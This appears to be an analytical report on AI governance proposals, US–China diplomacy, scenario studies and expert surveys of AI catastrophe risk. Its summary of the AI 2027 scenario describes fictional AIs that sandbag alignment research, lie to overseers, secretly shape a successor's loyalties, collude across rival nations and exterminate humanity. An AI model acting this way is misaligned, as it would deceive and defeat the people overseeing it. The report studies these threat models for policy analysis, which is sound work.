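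The chips they miss matter more as training methods improve. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage with them. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as they did up to early 2025, the hidden chips could do in less than four years what the country's whole stock can do now. The estimate therefore depends on algorithms improving much more slowly, which may be realistic, since researchers need large numbers of chips to discover many of the improvements.

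In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the plan's authors says that Plan A includes significant efforts to slow such progress. The plan also requires companies to publish their research, which helps outsiders look for dangerous practices and hidden loyalties but also gives any secret project every new idea. A critic in the same discussion would restrict publication and let Chinese and American officials watch each other's laboratories. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then learn about any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. The deal would survive only if both were too afraid of misaligned AI to do so.

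### A longer halt

MIRI's technical governance team would stop much sooner. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a draft treaty that would halt progress until people can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. It sets limits on the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

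| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would prohibit a training run of that size. People could keep using existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would pass the lower threshold in about a week and reach the upper one in roughly two years.

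The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the rules harder to enforce, since better algorithms could make a permitted training run dangerous. Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join. They estimate that an American pause alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

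Scher and colleagues disagree with Plan A mainly over how capable AI can become before it is too dangerous to use. Plan A needs AI as good as the best human researchers to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, because they fear people would lose control soon afterwards. They think Plan A relies on systems that nobody knows how to trust, while the AI Futures Project thinks the treaty gives up the AI systems most likely to solve alignment. Plan A's containment would have to work for years, and the treaty would have to hold for decades.

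Scher and colleagues believed that their measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them in November 2025, but warned that further AI progress could make the measures less effective. A year later, AI already speeds up much of AI research, so a halt at the point they intended would have to come very soon.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a way for countries to restrain rivals without a treaty. If one country tries to dominate the others with AI, they can threaten to sabotage its project. They might start by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, hack its power supply, and finally bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the major powers are already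 in roughly this position. To make the standoff more stable, they suggest that countries build data centres far from cities and make clear what would provoke an attack.

This approach is attractive because neither side has to trust the other. A country that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing ahead, because it may never get to use its lead. But nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is easy to recognise, and a bid for AI dominance may not be. Even with inside data and Anthropic's help, METR could estimate the company's acceleration only roughly. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a harder judgement with less information. Its government could start a war over an ordinary product by striking too soon, or wait until the rival was too strong to attack.

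The threat of sabotage could also lead countries to bury or scatter their data centres, which would make sabotage and inspection harder. Deterrence is probably most useful as a penalty for breaking a treaty. A country that knows where its rival's chips are gets clearer signs of cheating, such as the sudden expulsion of inspectors, than one that has to guess what is happening inside a private company.

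### Who would hold the power?

To stop secret AI projects, an organisation has to know where every powerful chip is and what it is being used for. An authoritarian government could use the same information to shut down opponents' AI while keeping its own. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty creates some routes to authoritarian rule, but they think the present course carries more of this risk. They reason that advanced AI would itself be a tool of repression, and that the treaty would prevent it from being built. This argument applies only to future systems, because the treaty lets people, and presumably police forces, keep using today's.

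Plan A would allow much more powerful AI, so it needs stronger protection. It lets several companies train models, opens their research to outsiders and gives the whole world access. But the United States and China control the hardware, and other countries are little more than observers. If both governments turned AI on their own citizens, no third country could build a rival system. Caplan thinks totalitarian rule would be most stable if people had no free countries to compare with their own, and Plan A's enforcement makes it harder for any other country to provide a powerful alternative.

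Inspections would also extend beyond chips. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise about ninefold in ten years, which could start a new arms race. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. The monitoring also makes it harder for anyone to use medical technology to build a biological weapon in secret, but it puts a large part of the future economy under international inspection.

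*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan only half a deal, because it explains in detail how governments would monitor computing power but has no procedures for making decisions. The two sides might disagree about whether a new model is safe. Giving each country a veto would protect against haste, but either could then hold up progress to win concessions on something else. The draft treaty does give decisions to an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members. It keeps the council small so that it can act quickly, which makes it more flexible but gives everyone else less say.

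A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement questions whether private companies would survive in such a world. The reader argues that a president who believed superintelligence was coming and extremely dangerous would take the companies over, and that the Defense Production Act might provide the legal means. That would produce the single government project that Forethought warns against.

The handover around 2040 is meant to guard against leaders who abuse their power. Alexander gives the example of a leader who attempts a coup and tries to launch nuclear weapons for no reason. An aligned AI that controls the missiles would refuse to launch them. But if researchers wrongly conclude that the AI is aligned, governments will have voluntarily given control to a misaligned one. Even if the researchers are right, it might be impossible to take that power back later, and an AI that can veto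 a launch could be the most valuable target for anyone planning a coup. Plan A reduces the risk by doing the handover last, after years of research, but it doesn't specify how much evidence would justify the handover.

### When an agreement breaks, or lasts too long

Alexander thinks the biggest danger of going slowly is that the agreement will collapse. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years in practice. If an AI agreement had a 5% chance of failing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 28% chance of lasting 25. Plan A therefore calls for solving alignment within a decade or two instead of waiting until everyone feels ready.

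The danger also depends on what each country has when the deal fails. In Plan A, both countries build many more data centres and use AI at the level of human experts. If the agreement broke in 2037, each could seize the machines on its territory and be close to superintelligence almost immediately. MIRI's treaty would leave both with weaker models and less room to expand, so a new race would start further back. A commenter on *AI 2040* suggests a version of Plan A that heavily restricts chips but lets algorithms improve, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself. It would also leave fewer chips for a new race, although the better algorithms would remain.

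The longer a halt lasts, the more intrusive its enforcement must become, because chips get cheaper. If the price of computing power halved every two years, the $500,000 worth of chips that MIRI's treaty allows outside monitored sites would cost about $500 after twenty years. Inspectors would then have to monitor hardware that nearly anyone could buy. Alexander fears that preventing this would require authoritarian measures or a general slowdown of the economy. A halt that began as a limit on the largest AI projects could thus become the regime that, in Bostrom's account of permanent stagnation, blocks new technology.

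Many who want a longer stop accept these risks because they think alignment is much harder than Plan A assumes. One commenter, who puts the chance of extinction or lost control at 98% if the major laboratories continue, wants to ban funding or teaching AI research. Someone who believes this would see little value in a ten-year plan if it failed the year after. The AI Futures Project takes seriously a similar option, which it calls Plan S. One author wrote that it "might even be better than Plan A".

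They also disagree about what people would do with the extra decades. A supporter of a longer halt suggests making people more intelligent first, much as someone might put off an irreversible decision until they are sober. The author replies that making the whole population more intelligent is unlikely even within 60 years, while a small group of enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. Better institutions and lie detectors could also help, but so much can go wrong over several decades that a later attempt wouldn't necessarily be safer.

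### The people who would die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases or ageing that superintelligence might be able to cure. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI leads to deaths that AI could have prevented, and compares those deaths to murder.

Bostrom (2026) examines this drawback in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only what would be best for people who are already alive, whereas his 2012 argument counted future generations equally. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a fatal disease, since everyone alive today will otherwise die of something. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it if it went well. Building it would then increase their life expectancy if the chance of immediate death was below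 about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is 42.

That comparison is between building superintelligence now and never building it, but a temporary delay can still be worthwhile. Suppose superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise stop ageing. Nearly 8% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year wait, so the risk would have to fall to about 13% for the survivors' better chances to make up for those deaths. With a six-month wait, it would only have to fall to 19.7%. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only while safety is improving quickly.

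In many of the cases Bostrom models, the best course is to develop the capability quickly, then pause briefly before using it fully. Plan A is similar but has a longer pause. MIRI's treaty instead stops development before AI can do the work that makes waiting worthwhile to people who are sick today. The best timing depends heavily on whose lives count. Someone who includes future generations would accept a much longer wait for the same reduction in risk, provided the wait itself didn't endanger humanity. Someone who doubts that superintelligence could stop ageing has less reason to hurry in either case.

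Alexander tells accelerationists that they would get more from Plan A than they expect from an unrestricted race. In the scenario, expert-level AI could cure cancer by 2035, and each person's yearly dividend rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about the plan, say the economy would still roughly double every year.

The reply works only if AI is as powerful as the AI Futures Project expects. If AI takes decades to change the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, these benefits won't arrive on time with or without a deal. The controls would still matter then, although Alexander says that in this case he is wrong about everything and none of it matters much. People would be living with chip registers, inspectors and a two-country monopoly to prevent something that was never close. A government could reduce this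 burden by preparing inspections now and setting the ceiling well above existing models, then lowering it only if warning signs appeared.

### What Congress is considering

The United States is nowhere near adopting Plan A, but in December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

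| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Relies on independent testers and sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Puts government testers inside companies and can limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the first of these proposals to address the feedback loop directly. Its regulator could require companies to set and keep limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on what they put into development. It could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research. The act is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican sponsor.

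Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it became law, though the government could order an emergency halt almost at once. If the bill became law in January 2027, the limits on growth would begin around July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, so the emergency power may matter more than the rest of the bill. An American limit also wouldn't bind China, and lawmakers who fear losing the race could use that as a reason to set the limit high.

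Concern about AI crosses party lines. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill in September. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but to pass a law they will need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. The White House has taken a smaller step on its own, giving leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

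### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China's official warnings about AI have become stronger. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI in an intelligence explosion could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest statement on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The government's AI safety framework also warns that AI may begin to accelerate its own development, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

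However, the *Qiushi* essay doesn't call for a slowdown, and it may express the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Chinese developers are pursuing the same feedback loop, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they may want protection from accidents and job losses but see no reason to stop at a particular level of capability.

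Besides the channel for AI incidents, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it "AI" throughout.

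Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said these included keeping people involved in major military decisions, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a rule could make an accidental war less likely, but it would be hard to check from outside and doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

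Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. These controls require the United States to track chips more closely, which could later help inspectors. But Plan A needs China to help run the system, and Beijing has little reason to help enforce rules that keep it behind. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they still have to settle import duties and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

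## What scenario studies and forecasts say about the odds

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow AI development. Some researchers have written detailed scenarios of what could follow. These show how one event can lead to another, but each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true exactly as written. Other researchers have asked experts for the probability of an outcome, which can cover many different scenarios at once. Such estimates mean little unless the outcome is clearly defined.

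### *AI 2027* and its two endings

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is racing a Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at tasks and often couldn't tell honest answers from ones that only looked honest. It secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

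An older model finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment research when random noise disrupts its network, which suggests that Agent-4 has been holding back on purpose. In October a whistleblower tells the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits at that decision.

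In the race ending of "AI 2027", the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that hide the warning signs, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins officials' trust with excellent advice. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military to let it build new weapons against China, while China's AI makes the same case in Beijing. The two AIs then arrange a peace treaty under which both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor that secretly serves the two AIs' goals. By 2029 most diseases have cures and poverty is over. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its drones hunt down the survivors.

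In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory between copies of Agent-4 and brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question the isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English but speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To make up for the lost time, the president uses the Defense Production Act to move most of the other leading American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

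In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain has an aligned superintelligence by April 2028. China's AI is misaligned and secretly makes a deal with OpenBrain's AI. Around 2030, AI helps protesters overthrow the Chinese Communist Party, and countries join a world government under obvious American control.

Even in this better ending, the superintelligence is controlled by a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. Members can read the logs of one another's use of AI, which makes it harder for one of them to plot against the rest, but people outside the committee have no comparable protection. The 2028 election stays fair because enough members vote to keep it fair, and the public gets a version of the AI with secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend this ending. They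 wrote the race ending first, as their best guess, and then looked for a more hopeful path from the same starting point.

Both endings of *AI 2027* combine several paths to a bad outcome. In the race ending, people hand over power willingly and live very well for about two years before they die, so an observer in 2029 could easily mistake their world for the flourishing one. The scenario puts humans' last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, when the economy is booming and nothing has visibly gone wrong.

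### How well has it predicted events?

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. They concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so that a change the scenario expects after 13 months would take 20. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%. These are some of the predictions:

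| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

The overall grade is 58–66% when Lifland and Kokotajlo average by category and 75% when they average the individual predictions, a method they trust less. They also found an error in one of their original graphs. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind it.

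The scenario's takeoff happens during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75% from about August 2027 to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it somewhat later because computing power and staff numbers would probably grow more slowly. Their group has since moved its forecasts much earlier again, after METR's findings at Anthropic.

So far, *AI 2027* has predicted the direction of AI progress fairly well, but progress has been somewhat slower than it forecast. These results test only the part that was easiest to forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, when AI starts to speed up its own development. Nobody can yet check the claims that matter most for the ending, such as what goals a system like Agent-4 would have, whether researchers would catch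 it, and how a frightened committee would vote.

### Scenarios for governments

*AI 2027* changes one decision and follows the consequences. Government planners usually want a wider range of futures to test a policy against. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five scenarios, built from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure and controllable it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces and how well countries cooperate.

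- In *Slow Burn*, progress slows and AI causes little disruption.
- In *Open Frontier*, progress also slows, but security measures fail to contain many harms.
- In *Augmented Growth*, AI matches most people at most mental tasks, the labour market adapts and the economy booms.
- In *Transformation Economy*, AI is about as capable, but it pushes people out of most tasks and much of the profit goes abroad.
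- In *Take-Off*, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks, misaligned systems pose severe risks and developers neglect safety as they race.

The first two scenarios show that slower progress doesn't guarantee safety, and the next two show that equally capable AI can have very different effects on society.

The office deliberately left likelihoods out of the set. For the first edition, in 2023, it took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative. One catastrophic scenario out of five therefore doesn't mean a 20% chance of catastrophe. The scenarios also assume that the British government does nothing in response, which makes them useful for testing policies but probably too gloomy as forecasts for Britain.

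The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios vary in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. Özcan and colleagues give each scenario different endings. The ending of their plateau scenario depends on whether one enormous training run succeeds. In *Big AI*, a few American companies dominate because nobody else can afford the computing power, and governments restrict open models. In one of its endings, *Silicon Blackmail*, these companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. The individual stories address whether people can control AI and whether countries cooperate, since neither of the two main variables covers these questions.

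| Scenarios | What changes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | One decision about a misaligned AI | A plateau in AI progress, or an agreement to slow down before superintelligence arrives |
| Government Office for Science | Six uncertainties | Likelihoods, the British government's response, and anything after 2030 |
| Özcan and colleagues | Speed and concentration, then a turning point in each scenario | Whether the situation in 2029 would last |

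The two sets of planning scenarios end too early to describe a long-term outcome. *Slow Burn* describes a slowdown of a few years, not permanent stagnation, and *Silicon Blackmail* ends before it is clear whether the companies will keep their power. A policy that does well in all of these scenarios could still fail against a danger that takes until 2040 to develop.

### What people estimate

The most widely quoted probabilities for longer periods come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for one of its questions, which 1,321 people answered. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since its respondents had not seen AI agents do days of skilled work or settle famous problems in mathematics.

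*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a newer study from late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* survey questioned AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes an estimate from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

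In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave no probability in the post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and gave a probability.

| Who answered, and when | Outcome | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
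| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | More than 10% for each of 18 risks |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from any cause | 2100 | 5%, about 3 points of it from AI |
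| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | More than 10% |

Each row describes a different outcome. People could recover from a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity. An AI could also take permanent control without killing anyone, which would count in the first row but not in the last three. People often blur these distinctions when they repeat estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)*, for instance, gives the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of one in six as the chance of extinction, but Ord was estimating the chance of existential catastrophe, which is a broader category.

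Paul Christiano's estimate of AI risk can be accurately quoted as 20% or 46%, depending on which outcome is meant. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him at 46%, between people who put the risk near zero and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. In a 2023 post, Christiano explained that 46% was his probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for most people dying.

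In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano said on a podcast in November 2026 that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that he called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano did not say a takeover this soon was likely, and a takeover need not mean extinction. Mowshowitz, who shares much of Christiano's concern, thinks it realistic but unlikely that humanity will lose control of its future during 2027.

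### Totalitarian rule and stagnation

None of these surveys asked for the chance of permanent totalitarian rule. The Forecasting Research Institute came closest, asking how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia count as authoritarian now. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by then, and a 5% chance that at least three will. But an authoritarian government need not be totalitarian, and it may last only a few years.

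Experts in the Delphi study placed centralised power among the five most severe sources of harm over the next five years. Their definition of catastrophe also included the collapse of democratic norms, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Again, neither finding shows whether the harm would be permanent. The 2023 question about "disempowerment of the human species" doesn't help much either. Respondents may have disagreed about whether it covers a dictator using AI to rule everyone else, since nearly all people would be powerless but one human would still be in charge.

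There are no comparable figures for stagnation, so people who worry about it have to rely on arguments about its causes. The lack of a figure is not a sign that the risk is small.

### Why the numbers differ

Some of the variation comes from how questions are worded and how answers are averaged. The 2023 survey asked about extinction in several ways, and the share of researchers who gave outcomes that bad at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). The choice of average matters even more. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%, so a journalist can make the same answers look reassuring or frightening by choosing which average to quote.

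Splitting a danger into parts also tends to raise the total probability people give it. The experts in the Delphi study gave each of 18 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Together, those figures imply only about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, even though 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than the Delphi study's million. The Delphi study counted some harms that the other question didn't, and its risks overlap, but the size of the gap suggests that people give higher probabilities when they consider named dangers one at a time.

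Estimates also depend on who is asked. When researchers put a version of the 2023 question to the audience of a Harvard event about AI risk, the mean was 50.5%, three times the AI researchers' figure. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than average, and the question had also changed slightly. Anthropic's safety staff may also be more worried than average, since many people join the company because they fear AI. But they see models before the public does, so their worry may partly reflect better information. Axios reports that critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their value and attract regulation that would protect them from competitors.

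Selection can also lower researchers' estimates, because people who think AI research is likely to kill everyone might choose other careers. In a survey of AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), many skilled researchers knew little about basic ideas in AI safety. Some might worry more if they knew the arguments. But worried people are more likely to read about safety, so the link between familiarity and concern doesn't prove that knowing more makes people worry.

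The way people build up an estimate also affects the result. If each of the six steps in Carlsmith's argument has a 90% chance, the conclusion has a 53% chance, about twice as high as with 80% for each step. A small change of mind about every step can therefore double or halve the result. The method can also mislead because the result depends on which outcome people break into steps. A good outcome may need six things to go right as well, such as working alignment, honest testing and restraint by rivals. At 90% each, the chance of success is 53% and the chance of failure is 47%. Someone who starts by listing what must go wrong will therefore tend to be more optimistic than someone who lists what must go right.

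### Three doctrines

The forecasts rest on different beliefs about what AI will be able to do. Amadori and colleagues sort experts' public statements into three doctrines. Those who hold the dominance doctrine expect a single overpowering winner. Those who hold the extinction doctrine expect people to lose control of superintelligence and then die out or be left permanently powerless. Those who hold the replacement doctrine think AI will take over much of people's work, perhaps with mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth, but won't overturn the military balance or end civilisation.

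Two questions separate them: whether AI will soon become powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else, and whether people could control it if it did. Suppose three people estimate the chance of losing control by multiplying their answers:

| Doctrine | Overwhelmingly powerful AI arrives soon | People lose control if it does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Dominance | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
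| Replacement | 5% | 80% | 4% |

The figures are only illustrative, but they show that two people can have almost the same p(doom) and disagree about nearly everything else. The second person has a strong reason to race, while the third may think the race hardly matters. The third would also be greatly alarmed by proof that AI was speeding up its own development, while the second would learn nothing new from it.

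Amadori and colleagues note that many experts hedge between the doctrines. Because they rely on public statements, they can't tell how common each view is. They also point out that the state that won the race might not remain stable at home, and a coup after the victory could be as bad for most of its citizens as a defeat.

### Does being right about AI progress settle it?

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a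 top score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September.

The record for 2025 alone is more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey run by the website AI Digest. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, and it reached 81%. But Lifland and Kokotajlo report that they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Superforecasters also seem to have adjusted. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the superforecasters' median date for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks was 2028, two years before the experts'.

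Todd's results are a good reason to give more weight to forecasts of the next benchmark or the arrival of superintelligence from people who expected fast progress. They also make the Forecasting Research Institute's estimates for rapid progress more relevant than those for slow progress. Using the experts' medians, raising the probability of rapid progress from 50% to 90% raises the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 from 6% to 9.2%. Certainty about rapid progress would raise it only to 10%, far below the estimates of people like Yampolskiy, so most of that gap must come from disagreement about what happens once AI is very capable.

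Skill at forecasting AI progress may not carry over to forecasting catastrophe. People who predict benchmark scores can learn from their mistakes every few months, but nobody has scored a forecast of human extinction. Company leaders may have predicted progress well because they could see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones, but neither advantage helps them predict whether a superintelligence would obey them. Superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, but they may be right that societies usually react before a disaster becomes total. In the 2026 survey, some forecasters gave that reason for doubting that AI would kill a tenth of humanity.

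*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagreed about the risk and what would change their minds. It brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were worried about it. The reasons for their disagreement matter more now that AI has advanced faster than most superforecasters expected. Sceptics who doubted the risk because they expected slow progress should be much more worried than in 2023, while those who thought people would keep control of even very capable AI have less reason to change their minds.
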